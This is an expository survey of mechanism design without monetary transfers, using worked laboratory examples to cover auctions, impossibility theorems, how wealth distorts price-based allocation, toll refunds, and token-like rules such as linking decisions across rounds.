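# Mechanism design without monetary transfers: token systems and fairness between rich and poor

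## What payments do in a mechanism

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making a joint decision when participants hold the relevant facts privately and may gain by misreporting them. Such a rule, called a mechanism, turns participants' reports or bids into an allocation and, where the group allows it, into charges. The economist Leonid Hurwicz formalized this idea in 1960. *Popular information*, the account that accompanies the Nobel prize, describes his mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) dates the theory's wide usefulness to 1972, when Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility, the requirement that the rule work when participants pursue their own interest and know things the designer does not.

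Much of mechanism design theory allows participants to pay in money, but many groups rule that out. Scientists share laboratory time, drivers share road space and charities share donated food, often without any price. A common substitute for money is a token that buys nothing outside the system. Tokens serve only some of money's functions, so this section first explains what those functions are.

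### An auction between two laboratories

Two laboratories want the same instrument today. An agent's value is how much it benefits from receiving the good in a given round. Lab A's value is 5 and Lab B's is 3, measured for now in hundreds of dollars. Each lab knows only its own value, and whoever allocates the instrument knows neither. Asking the labs doesn't work, because a lab that pays nothing for exaggerating will exaggerate.

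Suppose instead that the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. A lab that bids its full value then gains nothing by winning, so both labs will bid less, and how much less depends on what each expects of the other. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (William Vickrey, 1961) derives the bids for N bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the same maximum. Each bids the fraction (N − 1)/N of its value. With two labs, that is half, so Lab A bids 2.5 and Lab B bids 1.5. These bids form an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. The instrument goes to the lab that values it more, but each lab needs accurate beliefs about the other's likely values to work out its bid.

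Vickrey proposed giving the instrument to the highest bidder and charging the second-highest bid. Lab A's bid then determines whether it wins, but not what it pays if it does. Say Lab B bids b. If b is below 5, Lab A wants to win, because it would pay b for something worth 5, and a bid of 5 wins. Bidding more would change nothing, and bidding less would matter only if the bid fell below b, in which case Lab A would miss a profitable purchase. If b is above 5, winning would cost Lab A more than the instrument is worth to it, and a bid of 5 loses. So Lab A can bid 5 whatever Lab B bids, and the same reasoning leads Lab B to bid 3.

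A mechanism with this feature is truthful, or "strategyproof", meaning that reporting one's real value is best whatever the others do. This is a stronger requirement than equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy need only be best against what the others are actually doing. The auction is also efficient, since it gives the good to whoever values it most. When values can't be compared across agents, economists use a weaker test of efficiency, that no change would help someone and hurt no one. The auction is not budget balanced, because budget balance requires all charges and credits within the group to sum to zero, and the 3 that Lab A pays leaves the group.

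The same method works well beyond auctions. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. Without Lab A, Lab B would get the instrument and a benefit of 3. With Lab A there, it gets nothing, so Lab A pays 3. Lab B pays nothing because its presence causes Lab A no loss. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) gives a short argument for why agents should report honestly. A Groves payment credits each agent with the others' reported value for the chosen option, plus or minus an amount that the agent's own report cannot influence. The agent's total benefit is therefore its own value plus the others' reported value, shifted by a constant. The rule maximises total reported value, so an honest report leads it to choose the option that is best for the agent.

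Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, state the efficiency result for private values, where no agent has information that would change what the good is worth to another. The truthfulness result covers only an agent acting alone, so agents can still gain by colluding. If Lab B agrees beforehand to bid 0, Lab A wins for free and can give Lab B part of the 3 it saved.

### Where the 3 goes

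Returning the money to the labs gives the losing bidder a reason to overbid. Suppose the labs split the payment of 3 equally. If both bid honestly, Lab A ends with 5 − 3 + 1.5 = 3.5 and Lab B with 1.5. But Lab B's losing bid sets the price, so Lab B can increase its refund by bidding more. A bid of 4.9 still loses, but it raises Lab B's refund to 2.45 and reduces Lab A's benefit to 2.55.

Overbidding is risky. If Lab A's value had been 4, Lab B's bid of 4.9 would have won at a price of 4, leaving Lab B with 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 instead of the 1.5 it would have earned by bidding honestly. So the best bid depends on a guess about the other lab, which the second-price rule had made unnecessary.

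Sending the money out of the group restores honesty, but the two labs together now get only 5 − 3 = 2, whereas a coin toss with no charges would give them 4 on average. The 3 is not wasted if a university collects it and spends it on a second instrument. If the group has no natural outsider to pay, however, the money is lost, which economists call "money burning".

A more complicated refund rule does not help either. To keep the labs bidding honestly, a lab's refund must not depend on its own bid, so it can depend only on the other lab's bid. Suppose refunds of this kind always returned the full price, and let a bid of 0 mean that a lab has no use for the instrument today. Four pairs of bids are then enough to produce a contradiction.

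| Lab A bids | Lab B bids | Price to return | Refunds that must add up to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | A's refund when B bids 3, plus B's refund when A bids 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A's refund when B bids 0, plus B's refund when A bids 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | A's refund when B bids 0, plus B's refund when A bids 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | A's refund when B bids 3, plus B's refund when A bids 0 |

The top two rows contain the same four refunds as the bottom two, but these would have to sum to 3 in the top rows and 0 in the bottom rows, so no such refunds exist.

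### The Green–Laffont theorem and its price

This argument covers only refunds added to a second-price auction. It proves a general impossibility only if no other rule is truthful and efficient. Laffont and Green (1977) showed in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that the only truthful rules that lead to efficient decisions are the ones Groves had proposed. Holmström extended the result to narrower sets of possible values, provided that any value in the set can be changed smoothly into any other without leaving the set, as when values may lie anywhere in an interval.

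By the Green–Laffont theorem, no mechanism can in general be truthful, efficient and budget-balanced at once when each agent's utility is its value minus what it pays, which is called the "quasi-linear" assumption (Nath and Sandholm, *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, 2016). The theorem needs a rich range of possible values. If everybody knew that Lab A's value was either 0 or 5 and Lab B's either 0 or 3, the labs could give Lab A the instrument whenever it asked and Lab B the instrument otherwise, and neither would have to pay or have a reason to lie.

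Vickrey had run into the same obstacle in 1961, with a scheme for a whole market rather than a single object. A public agency would buy from sellers and sell to buyers on terms that made honest reports best for both, but it would always pay out more than it took in. Vickrey considered modifications to reduce this loss, but they either relied on outside knowledge of the right price or gave traders a reason to misreport again.

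A rule that is truthful and budget-balanced must give up some efficiency, and how much depends a good deal on the size of the group. Nath and Sandholm prove that any such rule, if it is deterministic and treats the options alike, must have a "sink", an agent whose values the rule ignores and who receives what the others pay. The fairer version picks the sink at random, holds a second-price auction among the rest and gives the sink the proceeds. With n agents, the one with the highest value then gets the good with probability 1 − 1/n. With two labs this is the coin toss again, because the lab left in the auction has no rival bidder. Mishra and Sharma (2016), in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, show that two agents cannot do better with any symmetric rule in which the odds of winning depend only on the ranking of the bids.

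Larger groups get much closer to efficiency. Mishra and Sharma's rule gives the good to the highest-value agent more than 99% of the time with 14 agents, while the lottery for the sink needs 100 agents to do as well. Nath and Sandholm also tested the lottery on real ratings of films and jokes, with groups of 10 to 210 people. The loss was about a fifth of the theoretical worst case in the smallest groups and just over a hundredth in the largest.

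The other option is to keep truthfulness and efficiency and return as much of the money as possible. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) studies rebates that depend only on the other agents' values. A simple one pays each of n agents 1/n of what the price would be without that agent. If three labs value an item at 5, 3 and 2, the winner pays 3. The price would be 2 without the first lab, 2 without the second and 3 without the third, so the rebates are 2/3, 2/3 and 1, and the group's net payment is only 2/3. With only two labs, the price would be 0 if either were absent, so no money is returned.

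### When one side already owns the good

A mechanism can keep full efficiency and budget balance if it only requires honest reporting to be an equilibrium, meaning that honesty is best for each agent on average when the others are honest too. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed this in the 1970s for agents who share correct knowledge of how likely each value is. However, an agent who already knows its own value may expect to do worse by participating in such a mechanism than by staying out.

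Suppose Lab B owns the instrument and Lab A wants to buy it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that if either lab may refuse to take part when it expects a loss, and no outsider adds money, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the instrument changes hands exactly when Lab A values it more. The result assumes that each lab knows its own value and regards the other's as an independent random draw from an interval. Neither interval has gaps, and the two overlap. Both labs are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains, and their utility is again quasi-linear.

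The result covers every bargaining procedure, including haggling, because of the revelation principle. A designer can reproduce the outcomes of any procedure's equilibrium by asking both sides for their values and then making the moves they would have made, so it is enough to check mechanisms in which people report their values and honesty is an equilibrium.

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider the case in which both values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, say 0 to 10. The best achievable procedure then transfers the instrument only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 2.5. A simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, Lab B, with a value of 3, asks for 4.5, and Lab A, with a value of 5, offers about 4.17. They don't trade, though any price between 3 and 5 would have suited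 both. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to contribute about 1.67 on average, which is as much as the two sides could expect to gain from trading.

This result also depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is efficient and needs no subsidy. Mishra and Sharma cite a 1987 result by Peter Cramton and colleagues, who found efficient and balanced mechanisms that agents will join willingly when they own the object in common. This precedent is more encouraging for laboratories that share an instrument, though it still requires knowing how likely each value is.

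### What a unit of money is worth

Every calculation so far has treated Lab A's 5 as a higher value than Lab B's 3. This assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, which is easy to overlook in the quasi-linear formula. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, state this assumption explicitly, writing that "we assume that agents have the same marginal utilities of income". Without it, a bid reveals only willingness to pay, the most money an agent would give for the good, which depends on wealth as well as value. Lab A may bid 5 because its experiment matters more or because it has a larger grant.

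The impossibility results rely on the same formula. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay. But when the formula doesn't hold, a money auction can be truthful and always give the instrument to the highest bidder without giving it to the lab that benefits most.

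A token is a unit of artificial currency that is useful only for obtaining goods inside the mechanism. A lab that spends a token loses no money but gives up the chance to use it on another day. In many designs, the spent token goes to the other participants.

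## Why payments favour the wealthy, and when a ban is the right remedy

One reason for banning the sale of goods such as organs or school places is that wealth affects how much people bid. The case against prices has three premises.

1. What a person would pay for a good differs from how much that person needs it.
2. Wealth accounts for part of the difference.
3. Some goods ought to go to the people who need them most.

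If all three hold, prices will give some of these goods to the wrong people. "Need" here means value measured on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Even if prices do misallocate the goods, this supports a ban on payments only if whatever replaces prices does better.

### A rich agent, a poor agent and one good

A rich agent would gain 2 units of benefit from a good and values an extra euro at 0.01 units. A poor agent would gain 5 units from the same good and values an extra euro at 0.1. Willingness to pay is the benefit of the good divided by the benefit of a euro, so the rich agent would pay up to 200 euros and the poor agent up to 50. The rich agent wins any ordinary auction, although the poor agent would benefit two and a half times as much. Reuter and Groh (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Unequal Societies*, make the same point with a billionaire who may care little for a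 good but still outbid an ordinary worker, because money matters even less to the billionaire.

The standard objection to a ban is that the poor agent might prefer the money. Suppose the poor agent already holds the good and the rich agent offers 100 euros for it. The poor agent would lose 5 units by giving up the good and gain 10 from the money, while the rich agent would gain 2 from the good and lose 1 by paying. Both would gain at any price between 50 and 200 euros, so a rule against the sale hurts both. This conclusion doesn't require comparing one person's units with the other's.

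The objection is correct for a sale in which the poor agent gets the money. When a third party owns the good and auctions it, the rich agent pays the owner, and the poor agent gets nothing. The table gives each agent's average gain under several arrangements, assuming a second-price auction with honest bids, so the price is 50.

| Arrangement | Rich agent | Poor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, owner keeps the 50 euros | 1.5 | 0 |
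| Auction, agents share the 50 euros equally | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Free lottery, no resale | 1 | 2.5 |
| Free lottery, resale at 100 euros | 1.5 | 5 |
| Gift to the poor agent, no resale | 0 | 5 |
| Gift to the poor agent, resale at 100 euros | 1 | 10 |

The lottery is better than the auction for the poor agent only if the owner keeps the money. If the agents share the money, the auction is just as good for the poor agent and better for the rich one. (Sharing also gives the poor agent a reason to overbid, as the previous section explained.) A price therefore transfers money as well as determining who gets the good, and the transfer is easy to overlook when arguing about allocation.

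### How much of demand is wealth?

Martin Weitzman's 1977 paper *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* compares a market price with equal rations. In its model, a person's demand depends on the price, their need and how much an extra dollar matters to them. Weitzman defines the ideal allocation as what each person would buy if all incomes were equal and the price cleared the market. The loss from any other allocation is the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal.

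Equal rations ignore differences in need, so their loss is the variance of need. A market price responds to need but also lets income affect purchases, so its loss is the variance that income adds to demand. If need and income are independent, as Weitzman assumes, the two losses add up to the total variance of demand at the market price. The price therefore does better when more than half of that variance remains among people with the same income. Suppose purchases at the market price have a variance of 10. If the variance among people with the same income is 7, the loss is 7 under rations and 3 under the price. If it is 2, the loss is 2 under rations and 8 under the price.

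So rations are better only if wealth affects demand more than need does, and someone with data on incomes and purchases could check this. A higher market price also favours rations, because differences in income then matter more. The formula compares only a single price with a single ration, and it leaves out the revenue, which Weitzman warned "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

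He also acknowledged problems with the premise that some goods should go by need. It overrides people's own judgement of what they want most, and the choice of goods (his list includes basic food, shelter, legal aid, medical care and education) is somewhat arbitrary. He accepted that letting people sell their ration tickets makes everyone better off, since sellers are compensated, but those who need the good most may then end up with less of it. And if the aim were overall welfare, he asked, why not give all the tickets to the infirm, or to Bangladesh? He thought some societies do treat the just distribution of certain goods as an end in itself, and he meant his formula for those cases, so someone who rejects that end has no reason to accept the ranking.

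### What a bid reveals about need

Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, considers a much wider range of mechanisms. A designer wants to give identical objects to the agents who value them most, but can learn only what each agent would pay and public characteristics such as age. Since a low bid may be a sign of poverty, the designer might like to favour low bidders, but then everyone would bid low. Under any mechanism, therefore, an agent's chance of getting an object cannot fall as willingness to pay rises.

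The best mechanism then depends on how average value changes with willingness to pay. If average value rises, an auction is best, even if the designer does not value revenue. If it falls, the designer should ignore bids and use a lottery, or rank people by their public characteristics. If it rises and then falls, the best mechanism is an auction with a maximum bid and a lottery among those who bid the maximum.

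In the example above, the agent who would pay 200 gains 2 units and the agent who would pay 50 gains 5. If the whole population were split evenly between these two types, an auction would deliver 2 units per good and a lottery 3.5. Condorelli constructs a less extreme population in which the average value falls from about 3.1 among those willing to pay least to 2 among those willing to pay most. In that population, money is also scarcest for the agents with the highest values.

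That pattern is plausible for some goods. Condorelli suggests influenza vaccines, which do the most good when given to people who meet many others at work. These people are probably poorer than average, while willingness to pay rises with wealth. For a good with no such link between need and poverty, a higher bid will usually indicate greater need, and an auction will do better than a lottery. (Weitzman's rations can win even without the link because his good is divisible, and each extra unit benefits a rich buyer less.) Condorelli concludes that opponents of medical markets can't just argue that treatment should save the most lives. They also have to show that patients' willingness to pay is a bad guide to how much treatment would help them.

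### Resale, budgets and price controls

Condorelli's lottery works only with a ban on resale, since otherwise the agents willing to pay the most would buy the objects from the winners. Che, Gale and Kim (2012), in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, instead find that resale improves the allocation. In their model a euro is worth the same to everyone, but nobody can pay more than they have, so a sale always moves the good to someone who values it more.

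Suppose that wealth and value are independent, that each is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, and that there is enough of the good for a quarter of the people. The market price is 0.5, because half the people value the good at least that much and half of those can afford it. The buyers' average value is 0.75, compared with 0.875 if the good went to the quarter who value it most. A free lottery without resale gives an average of only 0.5. If the winners may resell, the resale price settles at about 0.57, and everyone who ends up with the good values it at least that much, so the average rises to about 0.78. This is higher than in the market because some lottery winners value the good highly and keep it, but could not have afforded to buy it.

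Free resale also attracts people who enter the lottery only to sell. Che and colleagues therefore work out the best mechanism for a simpler population, with two levels of wealth and two levels of value for the good. In that setting, when budgets are tight enough, the best mechanism assigns the good at random at a discount, taxes resale, and uses the revenue to pay people who place a low value on the good a little cash to stay out.

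The two accounts differ on resale because they give different reasons why poor people are outbid. If the poor lack cash, resale corrects mistakes in the first allocation. If a euro is worth more to the poor than to the rich, resale still benefits buyer and seller but can take the good away from the person who needs it most, as in the 100-euro sale.

In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) study a market of buyers and sellers who privately know both their value for a good and how much they benefit from extra money. The planner wants to maximise everyone's total benefit, including the benefit from money. If one side of the market is poorer, the best design charges buyers more than sellers receive and divides the difference equally among the poorer side. If people on the same side differ greatly in wealth, and their trading behaviour reveals who is poor,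 price controls can be best even though they prevent some people who want to trade from doing so. In *Redistributive allocation mechanisms*, the same three economists explain that prices below the market level always sacrifice some surplus, but leave more of the remaining gains with people who are willing to pay little.

Economists call this line of work inequality-aware market design. Few of its results support a complete ban on payments, and most support a mixture, such as a capped price with a lottery or a price whose proceeds go to the poor.

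### Huesmann and Wambach on when a ban fits

The models so far are used to find the mechanism that produces the most welfare. Huesmann and Wambach (2025), in *When Money Shouldn't Buy*, consider only the narrower aim of stopping wealth from determining who gets a good, and ask whether a ban on payments achieves it without ruling out anything harmless.

They call a mechanism discrimination-free if changing the agents' wealth, but not their benefits from the goods, never changes who gets what. The payments themselves may depend on wealth. Any truthful mechanism without payments is discrimination-free, because it can respond only to how agents rank the goods, and wealth doesn't affect that ranking. This leaves open whether a mechanism with payments could also be discrimination-free and achieve more.

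In their model an agent's utility is θ + h(e), where θ is the benefit from the good, e is wealth and h is a function that rises more and more slowly. An extra euro therefore matters less to a richer agent. Willingness to pay is the amount k for which the agent is indifferent between buying and not buying:

θ + h(e − k) = h(e)

This amount rises with θ and also with e. An agent who already owns the good would want a different amount, c, for giving it up:

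θ + h(e) = h(e + c)

The selling amount c is always larger than k, because an agent who has just paid values each euro more than one who has just been paid.

For example, let h be the logarithm, so that losing a given percentage of wealth hurts everyone equally. Suppose agents with low need would give up 20% of their wealth for the good and agents with high need would give up 50%. The table shows amounts in thousands of euros.

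| | Wealth 100 | Wealth 180 | Wealth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low need: would pay | 20 | 36 | 2,000 |
| Low need: would sell for | 25 | 45 | 2,500 |
| High need: would pay | 50 | 90 | 5,000 |
| High need: would sell for | 100 | 180 | 10,000 |

Suppose first that everyone's wealth lies between 100 and 180. At a price of 40, every agent with high need buys and no agent with low need does, regardless of wealth. A ban on payments is stricter than its purpose requires here. It rules out this sale, and under a lottery some of the good goes to people with low need. It also blocks later trades that have nothing to do with wealth, since even the richest low-need winner would sell for 45 and even the poorest high-need loser would pay 50.

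Now suppose the richest agents have 10,000. No price separates high-need agents from low-need ones, because a rich agent with low need would pay 2,000 and a poor agent with high need only 50. A rich low-need agent could still buy from a poor high-need one and leave both better off, but only because of their difference in wealth. If the two exchanged fortunes, the buyer would offer 20 and the seller would want 10,000. Huesmann and Wambach prove that when wealth has no upper limit, any assignment that a truthful, discrimination-free mechanism can achieve with payments is also achievable without them. A good mechanism without payments still leaves some mutually beneficial trades undone, but no discrimination-free mechanism can make someone better off than it does without making anyone else worse off.

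The argument for prices at low inequality also works only if there is a gap in the possible benefits. Suppose some agents would give up 30% of their wealth. If wealth ranges from 100 to 180, they would pay between 30 and 54, so at a price of 40 the richer ones buy and the poorer ones don't. If benefits can take any value in a range, every price that affects the assignment divides some agents by wealth in this way. Every truthful, discrimination-free assignment is then still possible under a ban on payments, even at low inequality. Some worthwhile trades may not depend on wealth, but no truthful mechanism can select them without letting wealth matter elsewhere.

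A ban can even be fully efficient. If everyone has high need and wealth runs from 100 to 180, nobody would sell for less than 100 or pay more than 90, so after a lottery no winner and loser could agree on a price. This happens when the good matters a lot to everyone and people have fairly similar wealth.

These results support bans in very unequal societies, and the case for prices in more equal ones is weaker than it first appears. The benefits of a school place or a treatment probably vary by degrees, which would leave no gap for a price to use. However, a mechanism fails the criterion if even one agent's assignment depends on wealth, and a designer who could tolerate a few such cases might find a price useful more often. The criterion also isn't designed to help the poor. It would forbid the 100-euro sale, which the poor agent wants, and Huesmann and Wambach acknowledge that it can block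 trades that benefit both sides.

Knowing everyone's wealth only partly solves the problem. A designer could give a single object to the agent with the highest benefit and charge that agent what the runner-up would pay if they had the winner's wealth. This is truthful and discrimination-free, but a richer runner-up may still want to buy the object afterwards. When benefits can take any value in a range and a plain lottery is inefficient, a price mechanism can be truthful, discrimination-free and efficient only if everyone has the same wealth. A ban covers only payments inside the mechanism, so wealth can still influence the outcome through side markets.

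### Tolls and what happens to the revenue

Researchers have worked out in some detail how road tolls affect inequality. In *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy*, Gemici, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2018) model a large number of drivers who travel between the same two points and choose routes by weighing time against tolls. An hour's delay costs each driver an hour's income. They prove that any set of tolls makes incomes, after subtracting travel costs, more unequal than they were before the journey. This is because a richer driver can always copy a poorer driver's route, where the delay takes the same share of both incomes but the toll takes a smaller share of the richer driver's. In equilibrium, richer drivers therefore never lose a larger share of income than poorer ones.

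Suppose drivers can choose between two roads. One always takes an hour. The other takes an hour if everyone uses it, half an hour if half do, and so on in proportion. Without a toll, everyone uses the second road and spends an hour travelling. Average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when drivers split evenly between the two.

Suppose hourly incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A toll of 0.5 on the second road then produces the even split. The poorer half move to the slow road, which takes them an hour, as before. The richer half pay 0.5 and save half an hour, which is worth between 0.5 and 1 to them. The toll makes nobody worse off, but all the time savings go to the richer half. If a tenth of the travel cost is subtracted from incomes, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything), rises from 0.333 to 0.338.

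This calculation leaves out the toll revenue. If the road authority shares it equally among all drivers, the Gini coefficient falls to about 0.329, which is lower than before anyone travelled. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*. They consider any tolls that don't increase the total cost of travel time, with each driver's time counted at its own value. Each group gets back the tolls it paid, minus the value of the time it saved, and every driver also gets an equal share of the total saving in travel-time cost. Everyone is then better off than without tolls by the same amount, which cannot raise inequality. The refunds add up to the toll revenue, though groups that save a lot of time can have a negative refund.

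The scheme needs much more information than a toll does. The authority has to know each group's income, value of time and destination, and Jalota and colleagues present their results as the limit of what perfect information allows. When drivers have different starting points and destinations, a scheme that harms no group may be unable to bring inequality down to its level before the journey, for instance if the rich have a quicker road of their own. Different routes can also allow tolls to reduce overall inequality, and Gemici and colleagues construct networks in which this happens because only the rich pay them.

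Their evidence from real roads is limited. Singapore has both road tolls and high taxes on car ownership, and in data on tens of thousands of students there, those from poorer homes took longer to commute even after controlling for distance. This fits the theory, but there are no comparable data from Singapore without tolls, so the study can't show how much of the difference is due to tolls.

Together, the results suggest that tolls raise inequality mainly when the money isn't returned to drivers. One remedy is to refund it. Karma, a token that drivers earn by giving way, applies the same idea without money.

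### A ban or cash

A government could reduce inequality by taxing the rich and giving cash to the poor, while leaving prices alone. A theorem that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976 supports this approach. When people differ only in how much they can earn, and their preferences among goods don't depend on how much they work, a well-designed income tax can achieve all the redistribution worth doing, so interfering in particular markets is useless or harmful.

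Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, also allow people to differ in their tastes. They find that the income tax is still enough if taste doesn't change how much an extra euro is worth to a person, society doesn't care more about people with some tastes than others, and taste is unrelated to earning ability. If any of these conditions fails, intervening in the market for a good can improve on the best income tax.

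Healthcare fails the test because heavy spending on it may also show that someone is ill, whereas in Atkinson and Stiglitz's model it shows only that someone is rich. An ill person on a low income needs an extra euro more than a healthy person on the same income. A government can distinguish these two people by their purchases but not by their incomes. For goods like this, Doligalski and colleagues recommend subsidising small amounts and taxing large ones. A government could do this by giving everyone a basic quantity free and taxing private purchases beyond it.

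This supports intervention, but hardly a ban on payments, since people can still pay for more. A designer who can identify the poor also has gentler tools than a ban. Reuter and Groh show that the best mechanism in their model is an auction with minimum bids and subsidies for bidders who are likely to be poor. In the two-agent example, counting each of the poor agent's euros as ten would turn a bid of 50 into 500, which beats the rich agent's 200. To set this subsidy, the designer must know that a euro is worth ten times as much to the poor agent.

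Many of those who allocate scarce goods also can't redistribute cash. A university can't tax its laboratories' grants to equalise them, and a road authority doesn't set income tax. These designers can only choose between charging a price, with or without refunds, and charging nothing. A ban on payments makes most sense when wealth differs widely, bids reflect wealth more than need, and there is no good way to return the money. The drawback is that agents no longer give anything up when they ask for the good, so those who need it slightly will ask as readily as those who need it badly.

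## What can be achieved when nothing can be charged

Two laboratories share an instrument that only one of them can use in each round. Using it is worth 5 to a lab whose work is urgent and 1 to a lab whose work can wait. Each lab's work is equally likely to be urgent or not, independently of the other's. An efficient allocation would produce 5 when at least one lab has urgent work, which happens with probability 3/4, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 4 per round.

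When the labs pay nothing, both always claim 5, so whoever allocates the instrument can do no better than toss a coin, which produces an average of 3.

A cleverer rule doesn't help if there is only one round. If claiming 5 gave a lab a better chance of getting the instrument than claiming 1, the lab would claim 5 whatever its real value. In equilibrium, its chance must therefore be the same whether or not its work is urgent. A lab that gets the instrument with probability p then gains 3p on average. The two labs' probabilities add up to at most 1, so their combined average gain can't exceed 3.

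### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a much more general limit in the 1970s. Their theorem concerns rules that ask a finite number of agents to rank some options, without ties, and then select one option without using chance. If agents may hold any ranking and the rule can select at least three options, then the rule is truthful only if it is a dictatorship, meaning one particular agent always gets its favourite among the options the rule can select.

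A case with two agents and three options shows why. Labs A and B are choosing one machine to buy together: a microscope, a sequencer or a centrifuge. The proof uses two known properties of truthful rules that can select any of the options. Such a rule never picks a machine if both labs prefer the same alternative to it, and a winning machine keeps winning as long as neither lab moves another machine above it in its ranking.

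Suppose Lab A ranks the microscope first, the sequencer second and the centrifuge last, while Lab B ranks the sequencer first, the microscope second and the centrifuge last. The rule must pick the microscope or the sequencer. Suppose it picks the microscope (if not, swap the labs' roles). If Lab B then moves the microscope to the bottom of its ranking, the centrifuge can't win, because both labs prefer the sequencer. The sequencer can't win either, because Lab B could then have got it under its original preferences by reporting the new ranking. So the microscope wins even when Lab B likes it least, and Lab A can get the microscope whenever it ranks it first.

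The same argument, with the sequencer as Lab A's favourite and the centrifuge as Lab B's, shows that either Lab A can always get the sequencer or Lab B can always get the centrifuge. But Lab B can't always get the centrifuge, because Lab A might demand the microscope at the same time. So Lab A can always get the sequencer and, by similar reasoning, the centrifuge.

With only two options, a rule can be truthful without making either lab a dictator. One example is to buy the microscope unless both labs want the sequencer.

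Choosing at random doesn't help much. Gibbard later showed that with three or more options, the only truthful rule that treats all agents alike and always selects a unanimous favourite is to pick an agent at random and select that agent's first choice.

### Exceptions to the theorem

The theorem assumes that agents may hold any ranking, and truthful rules become possible when their preferences are restricted. Classical examples include single-peaked preferences and matching (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024, *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*).

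Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each agent has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose three labs share a cold room and their ideal temperatures are 4, 10 and 18 degrees. If the rule selects the median, 10, the lab that wants 18 can change the result only by asking for less than 10, which would make the room colder. If the rule took the average, the same lab could ask for 40 and get 18.

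Serial dictatorship works when each agent receives one object and cares only about its own. The agents choose in a fixed or random order, each taking its favourite from what remains. Each agent does best by choosing honestly, because its choice affects neither its place in the order nor what others have already taken. The outcome is efficient in the weaker sense that no exchange could help one agent without hurting another.

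In matching, both sides have preferences, as when students apply for training places in laboratories. Each student applies to their favourite lab, which provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and so on. Students risk nothing by applying to their favourite first, because labs don't penalise late applicants. So students can rank honestly, but a lab can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. No rule can make honesty best for both sides and also ensure that no student and lab would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

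These rules use only rankings, which don't help when both labs want the same instrument. Serial dictatorship then gives the same result as the coin toss, an average of 3.

### When a choice between goods reveals need

Offering several goods can reveal a little more. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) studies a designer who divides fixed supplies of several goods among many agents to maximise their total value. Agents' choices depend only on their relative values. A lab that values an hour on the microscope at 10 and an hour on the sequencer at 2 will choose exactly as a lab that values them at 5 and 1, so no menu can separate them, although the first needs both machines twice as much. But the designer may know that labs with certain relative values tend to have greater need.

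The simplest menu lets each agent take a fixed amount of one good, with the amounts set so that demand equals supply. Giving everyone the same budget of artificial currency and charging market-clearing prices has the same result. Tokarski proves that this is essentially the only truthful mechanism whose outcome can't be changed to help some agents without hurting others.

But the simple menu doesn't always produce the highest total value. Suppose there is one machine hour per lab, with half of the hours on the microscope and half on the sequencer. Half the labs are picky and value an hour on their preferred machine at 4 and on the other at 0. The rest are flexible and value an hour on their preferred machine at 10 and on the other at 9. Within each group, half the labs prefer each machine. Under the simple menu, every lab gets an hour on its preferred machine, and the average value is 7.

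If each lab can instead choose between 0.8 hours on one machine and a bundle of 0.6 hours on each, picky labs take the 0.8 hours, worth 3.2 to them, and flexible labs take the bundle, worth 11.4. The machines are still fully used, but the average value rises to 7.3 because more time goes to the labs that need it most.

The bundle also creates some waste, because two flexible labs with different favourites would both gain by swapping hours. It is worthwhile only if the difference in need is large enough to outweigh this waste. If the flexible labs' values were 5 and 4.5, the bundle would lower the average from 4.5 to 4.45. If picky labs have the greater need, the designer has no similar tool, because flexible labs would also take any larger amount of a single good.

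Whether flexible people have greater needs depends on the setting. Tokarski cites Cook and colleagues (2023), who found that lower-income households are less selective when applying for affordable housing. A priority waiting list for people who agree to take any suitable home could therefore direct more housing to lower-income households. With specialised school programmes, by contrast, a strong preference may indicate a child's particular needs.

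The two labs in the original example share only one instrument, but time on it today and time on it tomorrow are different goods. A lab's preference between them shows when its work is urgent.

### Linking many rounds

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007) builds a general mechanism on this idea. Each agent reports its values for many separate decisions, but must report each possible value as often as the designer expects it to occur. The mechanism then treats the reports as true and makes the decisions the designer would choose for those values.

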